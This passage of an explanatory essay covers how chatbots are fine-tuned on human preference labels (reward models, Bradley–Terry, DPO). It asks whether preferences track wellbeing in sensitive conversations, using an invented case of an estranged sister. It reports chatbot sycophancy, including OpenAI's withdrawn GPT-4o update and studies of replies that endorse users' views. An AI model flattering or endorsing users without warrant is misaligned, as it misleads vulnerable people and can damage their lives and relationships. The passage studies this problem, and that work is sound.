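# Fine-tuning objectives and human preferences for chatbots in sensitive settings

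## How chatbots are trained on human judgements

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model that its developers have adjusted to answer questions and hold a conversation. A large language model is a program that generates text a fragment at a time. Much of the adjustment relies on human judgement. People compare replies to the same message and mark the better one, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Developers call this stage fine-tuning because it follows a much larger stage in which the model acquires most of its knowledge from text. The *fine-tuning objective* is the quantity that fine-tuning trains the model to increase.

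Approval works well enough as an objective when the user can check the result on the spot, for example by running code. In other conversations, the user can't do this. A *sensitive setting* is a conversation about distress, health, relationships or a major personal decision, where the reply can affect the user's life afterwards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that what people want to hear in these settings often differs from what serves them. This is the difference between *user satisfaction*, how much a person likes a reply or conversation at the time, and *wellbeing*, how well their life goes over time.

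Such conversations are common. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before a trial of AI companionship. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, while 5% used products built for companionship. The 33% figure is only a rough measure of use in sensitive settings, because it includes casual company but excludes, for example, questions about a biopsy result. The sample also probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with AI, since everyone in it had signed up for conversations with one. Still, such use seems to be growing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with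 sycophancy* (2025) describes people turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree the company had not seen even a year before.

In a hypothetical case, a woman has cut off her sister after a quarrel, and night after night she asks a chatbot whether she was right. Reply A tells her that she was. Reply B acknowledges her hurt and asks how her sister would tell the story. The replies alone don't show which would do her more good. A may be what she needs if her sister has bullied her for years, but B may save the relationship if they fell out over a careless remark at a funeral. The chatbot has only her account, and training will make one kind of reply more likely than the other.

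### Pretraining and imitation

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not yet answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of web pages. Given the woman's question, a model at this stage might well write a second letter to the same advice column.

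Next, developers train the model to imitate good replies to a collection of prompts, still using next-token prediction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. Lambert puts a good modern set at around a million, and other models now write most of the replies. Imitation teaches the model to write like an assistant, but somebody has to write the ideal reply first, and few people could say what the ideal reply to the woman would be. Picking the better of two replies is far easier than writing a good one, and the next step relies on that.

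### Preference labels and the reward model

A *preference label* records that a judge, or *rater*, chose one reply over another for the same prompt. The rater may be a person or a model standing in for one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs.

Nobody can label every reply that a chatbot might write, so developers train a second model to predict the labels. This *reward model* takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

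P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If reply A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

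The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no zero point separating harmful replies from helpful ones. The labels are also relative. As Lambert notes, the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the one it was compared with. A rater shown two flattering replies to the woman's question may pick one, and nothing in the label will show that both were flattering.

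The formula also treats many raters as one noisy judge. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted their choices at about the same rate. If raters split over A and B because they disagree about what sisters owe each other, the reward model gives one reply a slightly higher score, which doesn't show why they disagreed.

### The training objective

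Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The chatbot writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It looks for the chatbot that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply to that prompt. E is the average over many prompts and the chatbot's replies to them. π is the chatbot in training, represented by the probabilities it gives to possible replies, and π₀ is the model at the start of this step. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is zero when their probabilities match for every reply, and it grows as π favours replies that π₀ would rarely have written. The developers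 set β (beta), the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence.

Developers include the penalty because the reward is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity they optimise in place of the one that matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kinds of reply that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from giving only a single high-scoring answer. They also give an exact formula for the best chatbot under this objective, in which the starting probability of each reply is multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

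In the invented case, suppose that 73 raters in 100 choose reply A, which corresponds to a lead of about 1, and that the starting model is as likely to write A as B. With β at 1, the best chatbot writes A rather than B 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.5, the share rises to 88%. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favor of A, so the chatbot almost never writes B, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it. The penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point but does not correct the labels.

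*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best chatbot's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, determine the difference in reward between any two replies, so DPO puts those probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the chatbot directly to the labels.

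Developers in 2026 use longer training recipes than this. Lambert describes many rounds of training, ratings from both humans and AI models in a proportion that outsiders do not know, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. OpenAI says the reward signals for ChatGPT reflect several considerations, including whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with the company's published rules of behaviour and liked by users. The relative weights of these considerations shape the resulting model, so ChatGPT is not trained purely to maximise approval. But no program can verify a reply about a quarrel between sisters, so training for that kind of reply has to rely on a rater's judgement of the text.

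### What a label leaves out

Each record contains only a prompt, two replies and a choice between them. In classical reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, and later rewards count too. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. The prompt can include a long conversation, but raters normally judge the last reply. The data do not show whether the woman rang her sister, slept, or came back the next night with the same question.

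The person who rates a chatbot's reply is usually not the user who received it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts, could mistake what the user intended, and could not see the context in which a reply would appear. For a while the team had contractors mark whether replies were potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Judging replies in a sensitive setting consists mostly of that speculation, since the harm lies largely in what the user does next. The labels also did not come mainly from such settings. Chat made up 8.4% of the customers' prompts in the reward-model data, while requests to generate text made up 45.6%.

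An outside rater does have one advantage, since a contractor who has never met the sister has no stake in the woman being right. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by John Schulman, a co-author of InstructGPT, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies. The worry is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or approving of the user when the facts or the situation don't warrant it. Having users label the replies would bring the labels closer to the person with the problem, but also to what that person hopes to hear.

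### Signals from the product

Companies collect judgements from users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two replies shown side by side. Companies also run A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets a new version and the company compares their results with those of users on the old one. OpenAI evaluates these tests using thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of usage. Many businesses also track retention, the share of users who come back.

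These signals come from the woman herself, but they still reflect her reaction at the moment of reading. If she presses thumbs up on reply A at one in the morning, the company learns only that she liked it then. If she returns the following night, retention rises whether she came back because the conversations help or because they have resolved nothing.

Some of this data goes into training, and some only informs decisions about what to release. OpenAI used it both ways in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for an update of its GPT-4o model, launched the update after test users liked it, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Both uses can affect what a company optimises for. A company that tests several versions and releases the one people return to most is partly optimising for return visits, even if no reward model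 scored them.

Commercial pressure works in the same direction. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward further conversation even when less would be better for the user, and that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a business customer might want a model that maximises time on its platform, while the platform's users might not. It is hard to judge from outside how much weight any one company gives such targets. The difference in duration between training and use is clearer. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers typically train models on approval in brief, isolated interactions and then deploy them for sustained use.

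Training on these records may therefore fail to help the woman for two reasons. First, a stranger's choice between two texts, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given late at night, is only a proxy for what she wants. Second, what she wants may not be good for her. Even if the labels captured her preference perfectly, she could sincerely want to hear reply A every night and be worse off for hearing it.

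## What the word preference can mean

The woman picks reply A at one in the morning. If a friend asks over lunch, she says she wants frank advice, and most days she wishes she could stop going over the quarrel. Each of these is a preference in an ordinary sense of the word, and a chatbot would reply differently depending on which one it was trained on.

### Five senses

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a choice. In the simplest version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person finds X at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered the approach in 1938. It is appealing because it requires no access to anyone's thoughts. If the woman chooses reply A when she sees A and B side by side, she has revealed a preference for A.

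A *stated preference* is what a person says they want. An observer can treat the statement as another piece of behaviour, or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. Suppose the chatbot's settings page asks the woman, on a quiet afternoon, whether she wants reassurance or frank advice about personal matters. She ticks frank advice, which favours B. When the page asks may matter as much as what it asks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people's stated preferences about an experience vary with when someone asks.

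People also have desires about their own desires, called *second-order desires*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to a 1971 paper on free will. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on their work. Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. In a passage that notes from Pomona College quote, Frankfurt argues that this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The woman may feel the same about her nightly question. If she wishes she did not crave a verdict, reply A feeds the craving. Reply B might feed it too, by opening another round of discussion, and a short reply suggesting sleep could suit her better than either.

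An *informed preference* is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reflected calmly. Philosophers and economists define these conditions differently. John Harsanyi, quoted in Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), asked what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Richard Brandt looked for the desires that would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want.

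Railton's wording makes a difference in the sister case. Suppose the woman doesn't know that her sister has been taking money from their father's account. If she did know, she wouldn't need to ask a chatbot whether she was right, but she might want her less informed self to hear reply A and hold firm until the facts came out.

Finally, people approve of or regret things when they look back. Suppose the woman never learns about the money, reads reply B, rings her sister and makes peace. A year later she is grateful for B. If she had read A every night instead, she might by then be content without her sister and grateful for A.

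So her click and her informed preference can favour A, while her stated preference and her later gratitude favour B, and her wish to be rid of the question favours neither. Better measurement would not remove the disagreement, because each answer is correct for a different sense of "preference". Anderson and colleagues note that preference learning leaves open which preferences count.

### The argument for training on preferences

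Training on preferences nonetheless has a simple justification:

1. A preference label shows what the rater prefers.
2. What people prefer is what is good for them.
3. So a model that maximises predicted preference does people good.

The argument is attractive because nobody at the company needs a theory of the good life. People's own choices stand in for one.

A label does not necessarily show what the rater prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that developers usually ask raters something narrower, such as how well a reply follows the instructions, or whether it is truthful and harmless. They call the answers judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". A contractor may mark reply B as more helpful to the woman, but still want to hear something like A after a quarrel with his own brother.

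A user's click is closer to a preference of her own, but the other options on the screen can affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit, but takes it when there is also an orange. Another guest stays for tea at a friend's house, but leaves on his next visit when the friend offers him tea or cocaine, because the new option has changed what he knows about the friend.

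Adding a new reply could have the same effect. If the woman also saw a third reply saying that she had never been wrong about anyone, she might conclude that the chatbot would tell her whatever she wanted to hear, and switch her preference from A to B. A standard reward model cannot represent that switch, because it gives each reply to a prompt a fixed reward, regardless of the other replies. Some researchers go further and argue that people construct their overall preferences when someone asks for them, so the wording of the question partly determines the answer.

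People also make mistakes when they choose. The Bradley–Terry formula treats these mistakes as random and more frequent when two rewards are close. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many mistakes are systematic, such as those caused by how a question is framed. Developers cannot simply learn the mistakes from the same data. They cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone does not distinguish someone who pursues their preferences sensibly from someone who has the opposite preferences and always acts against them. Nobody believes the second description, but ruling it out requires an assumption about human rationality that developers cannot get from the labels.

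### Choosing against one's own good

The claim that what people prefer is good for them has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, being well off consists of getting what one prefers. In the weak form, which Fumagalli takes from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson, preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and they are reliable evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and judge well what would do so. The weak form would be enough to justify training on preferences, but people do not always meet its conditions.

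In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's principle that self-interest alone moves every agent. According to the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen replied that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and that the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them. He used the word *commitment* for acting on reasons other than one's own welfare.

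The woman might choose reply B because she promised her dying mother that she would keep the family together. If contact with her sister makes her miserable, her choice is bad for her even though it is sincere and well informed. She has made no error, so better reasoning would not lead her to choose what is better for her.

People also choose things they would rather not choose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mathematically for online platforms. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. The platform in the model likewise tries to make users happy rather than to make money, but it observes only how long they stay.

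In the model, a user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. An impulsive part of the user, *system 1*, reacts first. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, a forward-looking part, *system 2*, decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to system 2 on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

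The part of the session that system 2 wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The part after that, when only system 1 keeps the user there, lasts p/(1 − p) items. This gives two formulas:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In this model, benefit means benefit to system 2, whose preferences count as the user's actual preferences. If the expected benefit is negative, the user does not use the platform at all.

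Suppose, for example, that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.75. When p is 0, the average session is 4 items long and the benefit is 2. If the platform makes its content harder to put down but no more valuable, so that p rises to 0.5, sessions lengthen to 5 items and the benefit falls to 1. If p instead stays at 0 and the content holds system 2's interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.8, sessions also lengthen to 5 items, but the benefit rises to 2.5. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these changes apart.

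If the platform keeps raising p alone, sessions are longest at p = 2/3, where they average 6 items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only p changes, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. They do not conclude that compelling content is always bad. If items become more valuable as they become harder to put down, say with v = 1.5 + p, the benefit rises from 2 to a peak of 3 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.84, where sessions are longest.

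A chatbot's replies can correspond to the items in the model. If each reply ends with a new question about her sister's motives, the woman may go on typing long after she has got what she came for. The model fits this case only loosely, because it treats items as independent of one another, while replies build on earlier ones, and because it concerns time spent rather than preference labels. It is also theoretical, showing that engagement and benefit can diverge without measuring how often they do.

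The model also depends on choosing to favor system 2's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, critics whom Fumagalli answers, see no general reason to think that people have a well-informed, consistent inner agent whose preferences are the real ones. The impulsive self is also not always wrong, since a woman who reaches for comfort at one in the morning may need it.

### Values that do not rank, and preferences that adapt

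Sometimes a person has no preference that a label could record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small bonus added to one would make the person prefer it, but here it might not. They call this a *preferential gap* and cite empirical work that finds such gaps in real choices.

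The woman may face a gap between loyalty to her family and her own self-respect. A rater who must choose the better of two replies still picks one, and the reward model turns that choice into a difference between two numbers. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single reward cannot represent a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention formats that could, such as a separate score for each value, or a range instead of a single number. But the chatbot still has to send a reply, and somebody has to decide what it should do when the scores conflict.

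Preferences can also be stable and sincere but still reflect what a person has learned to put up with. Philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Sen's observation that people who have known misfortune and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people from more fortunate circumstances. Martha Nussbaum has made a similar point.

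In a variant of this case, the sister has belittled the woman since childhood, and the woman has come to think that sisters are like this. She asks the chatbot to help her apologise. She likes the warm apology it drafts, says it is what she wanted and has no wish to want anything else. A year later she is glad that the quarrel is over. Almost every sense of preference now favours a reply that returns her to mistreatment. Knowing more might not change what she prefers, since she may already know every fact about how her sister treats her and lack only the belief that she is entitled to better. But many people have made a reasonable peace with a difficult relative, and a chatbot that treated every such peace as adaptation to mistreatment would often be wrong about families it knows only from one side.

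The three-step argument therefore seems to use "preference" in two senses. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that the word has one sense closely connected only with choice and another closely connected only with welfare. Labels record choices, but the claim that preferences are good for people is plausible only in the sense tied to welfare. The conclusion would follow if the same reply were always preferred in both senses, but that may not be true for the woman. Even if it were, the chatbot would be maximising a prediction, usually one based on other people's labels.

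### Other things a chatbot could aim at

Preference is only one candidate for what an AI system should follow. Gabriel, a philosopher then at the AI company DeepMind, compared six candidates, mostly for the case of one person and one system.

| Target | The system does what... | Problem that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | It may obey too literally, as when King Midas got the golden touch he had asked for |
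| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | People can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or unethical |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them, wish harm on others and adapt to deprivation |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | Observation alone cannot supply these, and a rational, informed person may still want something harmful |
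| Interest or wellbeing | is objectively best for the person | What is best for one person may wrong another |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values, and people disagree about them |

The woman's instruction might be "tell me I was right", while her intention is to find out whether she was. The sister's claims count in their own right only under the last target. Gabriel favours that target because moral principles can let users give some direction while setting limits that protect them and other people. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose the principles, since people will keep disagreeing about which are true.

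Later work has largely accepted Gabriel's case against revealed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that such preferences are not enough. His alternative has met more resistance. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises his definition of values as too vague to put into practice, and instead defines them as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A developer can ask people about these criteria. The woman might say that she tries to be fair to people even when they have hurt her, which a developer could not learn from a thumbs-up.

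Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to give up preferences as the target altogether. They describe the dominant approach in AI alignment as a cluster of four theses:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning the value of possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
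- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They accept that training on a single reward can suit narrow tasks, such as travel planning, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort, but they object to extending it to an assistant that helps someone across their whole life. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences, but not which preferences are worth having. People's preferences also change, and not always because they have learned something. When someone takes up a new way of life, neither their old preferences nor their new ones are necessarily better informed.

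Instead of preferences, they propose norms that fit the system's role, which for a general chatbot is that of a good assistant. A good assistant does not presume to know what a person wants. It acknowledges when a choice is hard and helps the person choose without declaring one option best. It respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and it considers other people. It would probably not give the woman reply A on her word alone. It might ask what she hopes will happen between her and her sister, and it would try to dissuade her if she wanted help hurting her sister out of anger.

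Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that RLHF already works this way to some extent. If raters judge replies by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, their labels are evidence about how those standards apply, regardless of what the raters themselves would like to hear. This removes much of the difficulty with labels, since a contractor can judge whether a reply treats a hard choice as hard without knowing how the woman's life will turn out. For the same reason, a high score does not show that the reply helped her. The norms can also conflict, for example when respecting her choice means helping with a message she will regret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms for society to negotiate.

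### Can better preferences rescue the argument?

Defenders of preferences can accept many of these objections and change which preferences count. Fumagalli argues that welfare can still plausibly be understood as the satisfaction of informed preferences. He distinguishes these from ideal preferences, which a person would have only with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences require accurate information and considered judgement, but they can be incomplete and partly inconsistent. He argues that they do not require a hidden rational self, because an economist can state what makes a preference informed without claiming that such a self exists.

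One method he discusses, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice varies with circumstances that should not matter, such as the time of day, it is undetermined which option is better. The method disregards choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake. If the woman picks A at night and B at noon, neither counts as better, unless, say, she picked A because she believed her sister had never written, when the letter was lying unopened in the hall. This sensibly avoids overclaiming, but a developer who discarded every undetermined pair would lose the data on exactly those questions where people waver.

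The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers a different defence. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists him among those who would align AI with human preferences, which a system might infer from behaviour. In Russell's proposal, the system treats behaviour as evidence of what people want but remains uncertain. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 60% likely that the woman wants comfort and 40% likely that she wants a challenge. A chatbot that treated the likelier answer as certain would send A every time, while one that accounted for the 40% chance would have a reason to ask her first.

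Neither defence gives developers a label they can collect today. At one in the morning the woman is neither informed nor calm, so nobody can record the preference she would have if she were. The chatbot lacks the missing facts too, since some of them concern her sister's side of the quarrel. Developers could show raters more of her history, ask her again at noon, or have another model predict what she would want on reflection. These are all reasonable ways to estimate her informed preference, but there is no record of it to check the estimates against. Fumagalli's critics add that different methods of reconstructing informed preferences produce different results, and that choosing between the methods requires a value judgement.

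Uncertainty is a way of handling evidence and does not supply a new kind of evidence. The chatbot that asks the woman what she wants gets a stated preference, and it still needs an assumption about how her answers and clicks relate to what is good for her. More data could make it surer of what she will click or what she will say tomorrow, but no amount would settle which of the five senses of "preference" it ought to serve.

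## Whose judgement counts

Whoever provides a preference label for a reply about a quarrel knows only part of what happened. To judge replies to the woman who has cut off her sister, developers could ask a paid rater, the woman herself, someone who has lived with a mental illness, a clinician, or even the sister. They would probably not all prefer the same reply, so developers have to decide whom to ask and how to handle disagreement.

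### Paid raters

A paid rater with no stake in the quarrel ought to notice flattery more easily than the woman does. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do notice it. They took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, answer each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies for three behaviours. A reply *soothes* if it comforts the user, *reframes* if it offers another way to see the situation, and *endorses* if it agrees with the user about what caused the trouble or who was in the wrong.

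"That sounds like a painful evening" soothes the woman, while "Your sister was cruel to you" also endorses her view of her sister, whom the chatbot knows only from her account. The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the default ones, but the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies endorsed less and reframed more.

Chi and colleagues then gave 94 American adults one post each, with its three replies and a checklist of these behaviours. Two raters with clinical training had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. By majority vote, the lay raters found 18 of them (60%). They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Labels from such raters would do little to train a reward model to score a reply that questions the woman's account above one that sides with her.

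Endorsement is not always a fault, since the sister may really have been cruel. The trained raters found endorsement hard to judge too. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement.

Raters' answers also depend on the question they are asked. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, paid teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and other people experienced in giving advice to compare AI replies with popular Reddit comments on problems of self-discipline. The raters ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness. Asking about long-term benefit comes closer to measuring wellbeing, but the raters never learned whether anyone had followed the advice.

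### Users and people with lived experience

The woman knows far more than any rater. She has read her sister's messages, and in a month she will know whether she herself is sleeping and whether she and her sister are speaking. But she has only one side of the story, she hopes for a particular answer, and she never finds out what would have happened if she had received the other reply. She may mistake an endorsement for a plain statement of fact, when a stranger might recognize it as an endorsement. Chi and colleagues did not test this, because their lay raters judged other people's troubles.

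Kumar and colleagues also surveyed 148 undergraduates. Many would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like agent or an ordinary chatbot than with a coach-like one. If users in general choose friend-like chatbots, they may unknowingly be choosing more endorsement.

People who have lived with mental illness know how a reply feels to someone who is unwell, and many can later reflect on that experience more calmly. For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental disorder in the past two years. Of these, 124 were university students and 211 came from an online research platform. The survey covered five qualities: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Empathy came first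 for 62.7% of respondents, but they considered the other qualities important too, and average ratings for all five fell between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5.

Safety was not on the survey's list, and the researchers added it afterwards as a requirement of clinical practice. The survey therefore can't be used to measure how much empathy respondents would give up for a safer reply. People who have had depression also don't know from that experience what a stranger needs when she has psychosis or has fallen out with her sister.

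### Clinicians

Clinicians have watched many patients get better or worse and can recognise warning signs that users and lay raters miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company drew on this experience when it revised ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 clinicians took part. Their tasks included writing ideal replies, rating the safety of replies from different models and advising on the approach. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

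Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also estimates that the new model falls short of its desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than the previous GPT-5 model. This estimate measures compliance with the company's own guides to good and bad replies. Outside experts had reviewed the guides.

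The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Some of this agreement is luck, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Two clinicians marking replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each marked half of them undesirable, and 68% of the time if each marked a fifth. An observed agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

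Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked more closely at why clinicians disagree. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, including empathy, likelihood of harm, and whether the reply was clear about the limits of an AI. Although they had first practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, their agreement was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to messages involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about replies to messages about ADHD.

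In interviews, each psychiatrist described a consistent way of judging. The first asked first of all whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided active harm. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third stressed cultural context, wanted a reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on the scale for limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the third nearly always gave it a 2, and averaging those two grades gives a 3, which neither of them thought right.

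Comparing replies in pairs would remove some of this disagreement, because a psychiatrist who scores everything half a point lower than a colleague may still rank two replies in the same order. It would not remove all of it, because two of the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. One's scores for empathy and for limits were strongly correlated (0.90), while the other's were only loosely correlated (0.40). Three psychiatrists are too few to show how often experts disagree this much, but their scores show that training and a shared scoring guide do not guarantee agreement.

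Clinicians also lose much of their usual evidence when they label text, because they can't see a patient's posture, draw on the history or ask questions. Jafari and colleagues' third psychiatrist pointed out that a user's risk depends on how isolated they are, whom they can consult and what they do next, none of which appears in the reply. A clinician labelling the sister case would recognise signs of depression in the woman's messages but know no more than any other rater about what happened between the sisters.

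### The sister

The sister could supply that missing account. She also has a lot to lose, since a chatbot that tells the woman every night that she was right may help make the break permanent. But nobody asks her, and she may not know the conversations exist.

Giving the sister a vote would not be a good remedy. To ask for it, a company would have to reveal what the woman had said in confidence. The sister also has a stake in the answer and might mark down even an accurate reply if it put her in the wrong. If she had abused the woman, she would gain a say in how the chatbot talks to her victim.

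A more practical approach is to have other judges consider her interests. Chi and colleagues came close to this by measuring whether a reply agrees with the user's moral judgement of other people. Friend-style replies agreed 7 percentage points more often than therapist-style replies. A developer could use such a measure to discourage verdicts on people who are not there to respond, but it would also discourage deserved verdicts unless the judge knew which ones were deserved.

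OpenAI's clinical work touches on third parties in two ways. The 2025 report says the company wants ChatGPT to respect and support users' real-world relationships. This helps the sister if the relationship is good for the woman, but it gives no separate weight to the sister's interests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company, with help from the same network of clinicians, trained ChatGPT to recognise signs that a user may intend to harm others, including signs spread across several conversations. This would give the sister some protection if the woman were planning to attack her, but not if the chatbot merely helped the woman to think badly of her.

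### What happens when developers pool the labels

Training one reward model on everyone's labels seems fair, because each choice counts equally. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out mathematically what this training does when people disagree for reasons missing from the data. These reasons, which they call *hidden context*, include who the judge is, what they have at stake, and the time of day they are answering.

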